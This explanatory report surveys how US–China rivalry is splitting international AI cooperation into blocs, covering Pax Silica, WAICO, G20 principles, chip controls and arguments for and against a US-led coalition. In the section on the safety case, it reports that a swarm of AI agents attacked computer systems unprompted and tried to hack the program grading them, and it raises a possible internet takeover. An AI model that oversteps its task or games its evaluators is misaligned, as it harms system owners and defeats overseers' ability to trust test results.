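# US–China rivalry and the division of international AI cooperation into blocs

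## How governments cooperate on AI, and what makes a bloc

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through many bodies, and the United States and China, the two leading powers in the technology, both belong to only some of them. On 2 September 2026 ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes both countries, met in North Carolina and endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a non-binding text that favours light regulation. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that every G20 nation had backed it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). On 15 November the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Britain, Israel, two Gulf states (Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and five countries in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, India,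 Singapore and Australia). All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that does not include China. The declaration, published in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), does not name China. But Mao Ning, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the sector, as reported in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

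The two agreements are compatible because the G20 ministers agreed on how a government might regulate AI at home, while the ten signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to guard, and with whom.

### Models, chips and shared dangers

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which developers adjust by training it on vast amounts of text, images and other data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a model may stop qualifying within months. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Some developers keep the parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Others, including many Chinese firms, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Other governments therefore face a choice between America's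 most advanced chips and systems and China's cheaper open ones, according to the Associated Press report *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (ABC News, 2026). A developer can also copy some of a rival's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. US officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

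Since 29 September 2026 the US administration has called all AI "super intelligence", or SI, which causes confusion because researchers usually reserve the term for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. The November declaration includes a footnote stating that for some participants the phrase refers to artificial intelligence.

AI developers need specialised chips because training a model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, most of which can run at the same time, and these chips do them far faster than ordinary processors. A frontier developer uses tens of thousands of them for weeks or months to train a model, then uses the same kind of chip to run it for users. A country's stock of chips therefore limits both how ambitious a model its firms can train and how much work the model can do afterwards. No country makes these chips alone. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon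 Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes part of the supply chain, in which Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials, South Korea dominates advanced memory, and Australia provides minerals. Further up the chain, China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of roughly 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in the editorial.

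Governments can also police chips more easily than models, because chips have to be shipped, while a model is a file that people can copy within hours if someone steals it or its developer releases it. The United States therefore relies on export controls, which require a licence to sell, or give access to, goods such as advanced AI chips.

Even governments that want to win this contest may need their rivals' cooperation, because several of AI's dangers cross borders. An AI agent, a system that acts on computers with little supervision, might break into a foreign power network because somebody gave it careless instructions. The government whose network was breached sees an intrusion from a rival's territory and cannot easily tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Misuse also crosses borders, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen will look for the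 model with the weakest safeguards, wherever its developer is based. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Racing can lead rival countries to release AI systems without enough testing. Suppose one more round of testing before release would lower the chance of a serious accident by *p*. Let *L* be the harm the accident would do to a country, and *D* the harm from losing ground to a rival that does not wait. The country will test without an agreement if *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. If *D* is greater, it will release early, and so will a rival that reasons the same way. If both waited, neither would lose ground to the other, so most of *D* would vanish and both could end up better off. An agreement is therefore most useful when fear of the rival is what stops a country from testing. A country that would test anyway has little need for one, and a government that thinks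 *p* is tiny will see no reason to agree. An agreement also helps little if neither side can check that the other is waiting.

President Donald Trump expressed a typical version of the racing view after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and put the American lead at a year or more.

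### The bodies where governments meet

The main international bodies that governments use to cooperate on AI were set up for other purposes, and most cannot require a state to do anything about AI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has about forty members, most of them rich market democracies. China is not a member. Members decide by mutual agreement and can adopt decisions, which bind them, or recommendations, which do not. They adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Countries outside the organisation may formally adhere to it.

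The G20 brings together nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its presidency rotates, with the United States holding it in 2026. Members work by consensus and issue statements that carry political weight but no legal force. In the same week in North Carolina, China accepted the innovation ministers' statement but only part of the finance ministers' statement, because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The finance text was issued as a G20 (2026) "Chair's Statement", a label that hosts tend to use when members do not reach consensus.

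Nearly every state, 193 in all, belongs to the United Nations (UN). Each has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each hold a veto there. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) doubts that much will come of them. He argues that they cannot produce binding rules and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

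Technical standards come from non-governmental bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations, one per country. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI in which both American and Chinese experts work. Experts draft a standard, which passes if two-thirds of the participating national members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Companies follow these standards voluntarily, unless a regulator or a customer insists. The standards also have some indirect legal weight, since members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist.

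Lawyers divide this output into hard law (statutes and regulations) and soft law (principles, codes of conduct, certifications and standards). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses this division and describes a field with so many principles and standards that firms are unsure which to follow. Almost everything on AI that both the United States and China have accepted is soft law.

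### Four layers of cooperation

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick expected AI to be governed by a "regime complex" of several institutions, each covering some areas, rather than by a single global authority. By 2026 this had turned out about right, so the question of whether two countries "cooperate on AI" is too coarse. It helps to separate four layers of cooperation.

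The access layer covers who may buy chips, refine minerals, build data centres or use the best AI models. At this layer, a supplier can hurt a customer by refusing access.

General principles are much easier to agree on. A government can endorse the idea that AI should be secure and trustworthy without giving anything up, particularly if the text leaves the application to each country. The September ministers' statement, G20 (2026), takes this approach and calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty". It also endorses "resilient, diversified supply chains". The November declaration repeats that phrase almost word for word but adds that the supply chains should be trusted, and Washington and Beijing disagree mostly about who counts as trusted.

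Technical standards and tests are forms of cooperation that fall between principles and access. A safety standard is an agreed, checkable requirement or test method for the risks of an AI system. For example, a standard based on the principle that models should be secure would specify the attacks to try on a model, the number of attempts, and the failure rate at which the model does not pass. Standards draw on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Countries can share standards and evaluations without having the same laws. Faveri and colleagues count it as "regulatory interoperability" when several countries write the same standard into rules that otherwise differ.

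Crisis communication requires less agreement on values than other forms of cooperation. Two governments need only agree on what counts as an incident, whom to call, and how fast.

In the week of the November declaration, the United States was tightening access to AI chips while negotiating with China about safety warnings and, more tentatively, about testing. On 15 November the United States and its nine partners signed their pact on sensitive technologies. Within a day, according to The Standard, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad. On 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Shortly before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and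 share ways of testing advanced systems.

The emergency hotline that the US and China agreed to build was not yet operating, VOA reported on 16 November, and communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Friction over chips also formed the backdrop to the Shenzhen talks, and both sides warned that rivalry over technology could still strain relations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper drawing on 714 documents from the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO, argues that governments should cooperate domain by domain, without waiting for comprehensive agreement on principles. Events in November suggest that they can start that way, but the friction over chips is a difficulty for this strategy,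 because it is harder to say whether cooperation in other domains would survive a dispute over them.

### Blocs, alliances and open organisations

A useful definition of an AI "bloc" is a group of states that cooperate on AI on terms that exclude a rival or discourage membership of a rival group. Newspapers use the word more loosely. A group of friendly states without such terms is not a bloc.

An alliance differs from a bloc because a treaty obliges its members to help each other, usually militarily, as in NATO. States can form an AI bloc without this duty, and allies can trade freely with the other side.

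A small-group agreement involves only a few states, usually because their interests match, but it does not penalise anyone for dealing with outsiders. Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed one on digital trade, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, in 2020. South Korea has since joined, and China applied to do so in 2021. An open organisation lets any state join on the same published terms.

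Pax Silica has features of several of these types. Seven countries signed its founding text in December 2025, published by Australia's Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025). The text states intentions ("we encourage", "we seek", "we intend") and has no mutual-defence clause, so Pax Silica is not an alliance. On that text alone it would be a small-group agreement, but by mid-2026 it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At the launch, the State Department said that it was not meant to isolate any one country.

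The exclusive terms came later, and only from the United States. In August 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported on a draft US letter warning 35 governments, signatories of Pax Silica or of a related statement on AI, that they could not also join China's framework. By October the State Department was saying publicly that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, ABC News reported. This term discourages membership of a rival group, so Pax Silica is a bloc by the definition above. But Washington announced the term itself, and it appears in neither declaration. Its force depends on whether Washington acts on it. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and China's organisation three weeks later, and The Standard still counted it as a member of both after the Shenzhen summit.

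China's organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its legal form is more formal and its terms are looser. WAICO rests on a treaty, with a Council that decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. Membership is open to all states, and Magliveras finds no criteria in the treaty that an applicant must meet. Applicants do need the Council's approval, and the absence of criteria makes a refusal easier to justify. Still, the published terms don't exclude the United States or forbid members to join Pax Silica.

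WAICO's membership is open but lopsided. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including eight states that joined soon after the founders. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are members, but no country in the G7 group of rich democracies is. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards by members with little technical capacity of their own. The second outcome could tie those members to Chinese technology even without rules requiring exclusivity.

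## The case for a US-led coalition without China

The case for cooperating on AI without China rests on four claims:

1. A country that leads in advanced AI will gain decisive military and economic power over the others.
2. If China led, its government would use that power to repress people and to coerce countries that depend on it.
3. The United States and its friends together control most of the scarce inputs that advanced AI needs.
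4. They should therefore pool those inputs and deny them to China.

The main advocates of a US-led coalition emphasize different arguments. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, talks mostly about supply chains and coercion, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, focuses more on military power and AI safety.

### Power, coercion and scarce inputs

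Amodei makes the boldest defence of the claim about power in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a data centre that runs the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones. He suggests that its army, fighting a country only three years behind in AI, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

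A lead matters this much only if it lasts. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this as the main reason progress has been so much faster since the summer. A country whose AI speeds up its own research could pull further ahead each year. Trump puts the claim more simply: "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). But followers can narrow the gap by copying published methods and distilling a leader's models, and nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger.

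In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this claim more than he demonstrates it. A country might lead in some abilities but not others, and a slightly better model would not obviously produce military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and minerals matter too. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues and that democracies need enough capability to deter an attack, but he doubts that they need overwhelming superiority.

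The objection is strong if the lead is only a few months. Amodei's comparison assumes a three-year lead, and Trump puts the American lead at a year or more. Chinese models have come closer to American ones, often at a fraction of the cost, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. So the claim about power supports a coalition only if the coalition can lengthen the lead. Amodei believes it can, and expects his proposed restrictions to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

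The argument about misuse concerns both repression and coercion. In the worse of Anthropic's two published scenarios for 2028, authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI and the best models automate repression on a large scale. Amodei argues that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas an automated drone army might obey it. He sees the same danger in democracies and wants legal limits on the American government's domestic use of AI. China, however, has fewer courts and elections that could restrain its leaders.

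In Delhi in February 2026, when India joined Pax Silica, Helberg said that America's friends and allies face daily "economic coercion and blackmail" and must choose between sovereignty and prosperity, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). There is good evidence that China can exert this kind of pressure. Beijing can restrict the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones, and NDTV reports that fear of such restrictions limits what Trump can do about Chinese AI.

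That evidence concerns minerals, however. For AI, the worry would be that a country runs its hospitals and ports on Chinese systems and Beijing then threatens to cut them off. The threat is plausible for cloud services, chips and software updates. It is much weaker for the open-weight models that Chinese companies give away, because nobody can take back copies that have already been downloaded.

Advocates have a stronger argument when they describe the supply chain. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* lists what each country provides. American companies design the best chips and build frontier models, but they need Taiwan to manufacture the chips, the Netherlands to supply the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, South Korea for memory, and Japan for materials. The Gulf states provide energy and capital.

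The United States needs partners because other countries can sell China what American firms don't. If three countries make a machine that Chinese chipmakers need and two refuse to sell it, the third can fill all the orders. A country that refuses alone loses sales without keeping the machines from China, so each has reason to refuse only if it expects the others to do the same. A coalition can help governments commit to refusing together. It can also compensate members for lost Chinese sales, for instance with better access to American chips and models. Amodei proposes a coalition of this kind, whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, so that joining becomes more attractive and staying out becomes a greater disadvantage.

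China has the advantage further up the supply chain because it dominates mineral refining. It also makes 70 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). The coalition is therefore well placed to hold China back by denying it chips, but not to protect itself by pooling minerals and refining capacity. This may be why the Trump administration restricts chip sales less than supporters of the coalition recommend. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China a less advanced Nvidia model, the H200.

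### The safety version

Amodei proposed his coalition before Pax Silica existed. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* called for an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The entente would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to competing.

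In his June 2026 essay, Amodei adds safety rules. He wants governments to require independent tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that failed. Coalition members would coordinate their rules so that companies could satisfy several regulators with compatible tests and regulators could learn from one another. Countries that are not natural allies could join by meeting the standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

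By September he had concluded that companies must also slow down. One reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He warned that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its competitors decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

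Under this plan, a lead over China gives the coalition time for testing, a benefit that has little to do with winning a war. If the coalition's companies are ten months ahead of China's, they can together spend up to ten months on extra testing without falling behind, but a two-month lead leaves them almost no time for it. In the racing calculation, a longer lead reduces *D*, the harm from losing ground, so a country will find more testing worthwhile even without an agreement, and safety will depend less on what China does.

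The argument holds only if companies use the lead for testing, which a coalition does not ensure. American companies also race one another. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support, which does not exist. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The US government thus shares Amodei's wish for a lead but rejects his proposed use of it.

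Chinese critics see a contradiction in the plan. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation to slow AI worldwide while also asking for restrictions to hold China back. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since governments often bargain while trying to strengthen their position. But a country that expects years of restrictions will spend them building its own chips, and may then see little reason to trust the offer when it comes. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that Anthropic would profit from the curbs because it competes with cheap Chinese open models. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims about China carefully, but it does not show that they are false.

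### Sovereignty as an argument against global bodies

US officials also prefer a coalition because they object to global bodies having any authority over AI, an objection that would apply even if China's intentions were harmless. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected every effort by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. The United States took part only at working level in the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. According to Brookings's summary, its speaker, Katie Strickland, emphasised adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment".

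Helberg has turned the objection into a proposal he calls "innovation sovereignty", which he contrasts with the "digital sovereignty" in the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. He argues that governments pursuing digital sovereignty end up duplicating one another's investments (Brussels Report, 2026). On this view, a country such as Greece is freer if it builds businesses on a partner's chips and models than if it spends its budget on worse versions of its own. Helberg also told the Financial Times that no existing grouping was built to manage the AI economy.

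This is a sensible point about cost, but it doesn't apply to the UN's new AI bodies, which have no power to bind anyone. Officials could reply that weak bodies sometimes grow stronger and that it is easier to stop one early. But that would be a reason to limit a global body's mandate, which a government can do while taking part in it.

### Chip tiers, export packages and technology deals

Before Pax Silica, the United States tried other ways to organise its partners. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion framework, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them. Every other country had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 top-end chips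 through 2027, with extra allowances for approved companies and for governments that made agreements with Washington.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American firms and insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. The second objection had merit. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were all in the middle tier, and all five signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. A coalition that depends on willing partners would have been harder to build while the United States publicly ranked them. One advantage of the rule over its successors was that every government could read what it was allowed to buy and why.

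In July 2025 Trump switched from rationing AI exports to promoting them. An executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department selects packages, which federal lenders can help finance. The order was meant to spread American AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from adversaries. Amodei thinks this approach misjudges the technology. In his June essay he criticises the "common instinct" to treat AI as an instrument of trade policy, because he expects it to reset geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did.

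The technology deals of autumn 2025 did more on standards. The United States signed non-binding memoranda with Britain in September, and with Japan and South Korea in October, covering AI alongside fields such as quantum computing and fusion. Each memorandum supports cooperation between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models, and the partner's AI institute. This includes finding better ways to measure what models can do and working towards standards. The Pax Silica texts have no equivalent clause. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) mentions the science and technology memorandum, but as part of the background to closer economic ties.

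### What the Pax Silica texts commit a signatory to

According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Others took part without signing at the time. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates were also at the launch, and that Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD attended as guests.

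The founding text, which Japan's foreign ministry published beside the joint statement, covers everything from minerals and energy to frontier models. The closest it comes to a promise is that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also accept the value of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. Each government therefore enforces only the rules it already has, and a signatory without export controls would not have to adopt any. Signatories also "intend" to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices, which leaves each government to judge what is appropriate. A country that signed and then did nothing would have broken no obligation, though Washington might object.

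Membership grew quickly on these terms. According to techieray (2026) in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, ten signatories joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new signatories were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. ITIF counted 25 by August and The Standard 26 in November. Tallies vary by one or two, partly because some include Taiwan.

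Many of these governments joined for commercial reasons as much as to oppose China. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions "new opportunities for European business" as well as secure supply chains. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees an opening for India in the equipment that supports the chips. Indian firms are already among the top ten suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear used in large data centres. Chinese AI companies are short of chips, so they have had to serve demand at home first and have passed up markets such as India.

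The second text is the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August 2026. In the version that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI systems. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", which extends the American exports programme to partners' products. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

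That summary fairly conveys the spirit of the statement but makes the duty sound firmer than it is. Signatories do not promise to repeal any law, and the text does not define "pro-growth". A government with strict rules could sign and maintain that its rules promote growth by making AI trustworthy. Still, the statement puts political pressure on governments only to regulate lightly, and the word "safety" does not appear in it. This is a difficulty for anyone hoping that Pax Silica might become Amodei's coalition, since he wants members to require tests and block dangerous models.

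Ten participants went further in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced by Tulsa Today, which defines what they want to protect. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The ten call protecting these "a shared endeavor" and state that each participant is more secure when all are vigilant, which resembles the language of a defence pact but without the duty to act.

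The new duty in the text is procedural. The signatories are "resolved to establish working groups", and the State Department has proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for supply chains, and SI security and resilience. A government that signs should expect to send officials to meetings, but it does not have to accept the groups' recommendations.

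Cooperation on safety would most likely take place in the group on SI security and resilience. Its name could cover tests of dangerous models, and the declaration's definition of sensitive technologies includes those whose "misuse could pose significant risks" to national or economic security, which could well describe a frontier model that helps with cyberattacks. But the rest of the declaration is about theft, disruption and hostile control, so the group would most naturally work on protecting AI systems from outsiders. The governments have yet to agree on its mandate, which will determine whether it also works to protect people from harm caused by AI systems.

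### Excluding a country without naming it

None of these texts mentions China, but everyone involved knows they are about China. The signatories exclude it partly through their choice of wording. In the founding text, they favour "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices" and oppose overcapacity, dumping and "non-market policies", which are the usual Western complaints about Chinese industry. A government that accepted this wording would find it awkward to propose China for membership.

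None of the texts defines "trusted" or "hostile" or sets out an application procedure. Existing members, and in practice the United States, decide whom to invite, so there is no published test that China could pass by changing its conduct. Amodei's version of the coalition would at least have one, because countries would qualify by meeting common standards.

Restrictions on China's access to chips come from national law. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips, which targets companies headquartered in China, came out on the day of the San Francisco signing. The declaration did not create that rule, but it gives the United States a forum for asking partners to help enforce it.

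Not mentioning China lets partners sign without announcing a break with a large customer. The Standard reports that, days after the San Francisco signing, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation with Chinese leaders on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Both countries could do so because they had not called China hostile. For Washington, the weakness of this approach is that ten governments can agree to keep technology from "hostile actors" and still disagree about whether a particular Chinese company is one.

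### Objections and replies

The term "trusted partner" is vague, which troubles people who want the coalition to uphold political principles. Amodei would begin with democracies, but Pax Silica includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies. At the June summit, Helberg praised the Emirates' courage and reaffirmed that Washington valued the relationship, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). His defenders can answer that a supply chain needs energy, capital and minerals wherever they are, and that strict political criteria would have kept the group small. That is a good answer if the coalition's purpose is to secure inputs, but a poor one if the purpose is to stop AI-powered repression, because then members' conduct at home ought to matter.

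Funding is a more concrete problem. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A project to verify cargo by computer, starting in Panama, has a ceiling of $50 million, but its public listing showed total funding of zero, which may be a clerical error. Even the full $250 million is a small fraction of the cost of one advanced chip factory, which is well over $10 billion.

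Officials can reply that the fund is meant to attract private and sovereign-wealth money, and that the initiative has physical projects, most notably a planned 4,000-acre economic zone north of Manila in the Philippines. They would need a lot of that money. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* supports the initiative's aims but expects it to fall short unless more is done. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* considers the effort novel but leaves open whether it will succeed. Neither paper argues against having a coalition, but they show how far this one has to go before it could change what China can buy or build.

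Distrust of the United States is the hardest objection, because the argument about coercion also applies to Washington. If dependence on a foreign power is dangerous, partners should worry about depending on the United States. In December 2025, days after Britain signed the Pax Silica Declaration, the United States paused its technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade disputes. NDTV reports that Trump's tariffs alienated many of the Southeast Asian countries whose help he now needs to close loopholes in the chip controls. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of America's most capable models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Any foreign hospital or bank that relied on those models would have lost access to them.

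The best reply is that the United States also depends on its partners. It cannot make advanced AI without Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, so those partners could retaliate if it mistreated them. Perhaps half a dozen members have this leverage. Greece, Costa Rica and El Salvador supply nothing comparable, and they are choosing between two large suppliers, either of which could cut them off. They might reasonably prefer the United States for its independent courts and freer press, but they would be relying on American institutions rather than their own bargaining power.

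In a launch statement carried by LatestLY, the State Department said Pax Silica "is not about isolating others" but about coordinating with partners who want to stay competitive. That claim is defensible on the founding text alone, but harder to reconcile with Helberg's description that same month. He told reporters that the strategy was to build an advantage "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", a phrase that seems to cover friendly competitors too. Since October the department has also been warning partners away from rival initiatives. Even if a government calls this coordination, the effect on a country that wants to work with both sides is much the same as isolation.

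In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argues for keeping the coalition but narrowing its aims. He favours limiting China's access to technology that threatens American security, but warns against trying to separate whole industries. He expects that developing countries will not divide into two economic camps, and will ignore lectures from Washington if Chinese models are cheaper and America offers no alternative. He also points to a risk that advocates of denying China technology seldom consider. China's reliance on the world economy makes an invasion of Taiwan more damaging for its leaders, so a coalition that ended this reliance would remove a restraint on war. Controls on the most advanced chips would probably leave most of that restraint in place. The San Francisco Declaration covers ports, power grids and digital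 platforms, so it could have a much wider effect if its signatories enforced it.

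## China's case for open membership and a central role for the UN

Chinese leaders argue that AI will change every country, so every country should have a say in its rules and a fair chance to use it. They reject the idea that a group of trusted partners should decide who gets advanced AI. They see the UN as the natural place to work this out because nearly every state already belongs to it. Wang and Jiang, researchers at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, describe the imbalance behind this position, in which a few countries and companies dominate computing power, data, models and standard-setting, while many developing countries lack infrastructure and struggle to afford access. China is one of those few countries, which complicates its claim to speak for the others but doesn't make it unreasonable.

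### From principles to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The initiative is a short statement of principles, which China (2025) submitted again to a UN commission on science and technology two years later. It calls for governments to give development and security equal weight, and states that all countries have the same right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that hold other countries back or disrupt the supply chain. A government that accepted that position would find it hard to defend export controls on chips. The initiative also calls for risk-based testing and for talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

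China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan, *Winning the Race*. The Chinese plan, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. The published parameters of an open-weight model fit that definition quite well, but chips do not, because two companies cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. The plan seems to use the term more loosely, to mean that countries ought to share the benefits of AI.

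Most of the plan's thirteen points cover practical matters such as data centres, shared data, open-source software and training. On safety, the plan proposes a system for testing AI risks and sharing information about threats. It leaves technical standards largely to existing bodies such as ISO and IEC, and treats the UN as the main channel for governance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

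Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after the new organisation's founders signed their agreement. He argued that AI governance should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and not a "solo performance by one country". He did not mention the United States, but he warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Developing Telecoms, *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO*). *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026), a sympathetic account, quotes his request that countries help the Global South build its capacity and avoid a "new historical injustice".

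China's objection to exclusion changed little between 2023 and 2026. Its 2023 initiative proposed discussing an AI institution inside the UN, but in 2026 China founded one outside it.

### Why every state should have a seat

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). For example, if ten governments agreed on what an AI system must refuse to do, and their companies built that rule into products they sold everywhere, people in Kenya would live with a rule that nobody answerable to them had helped to write.

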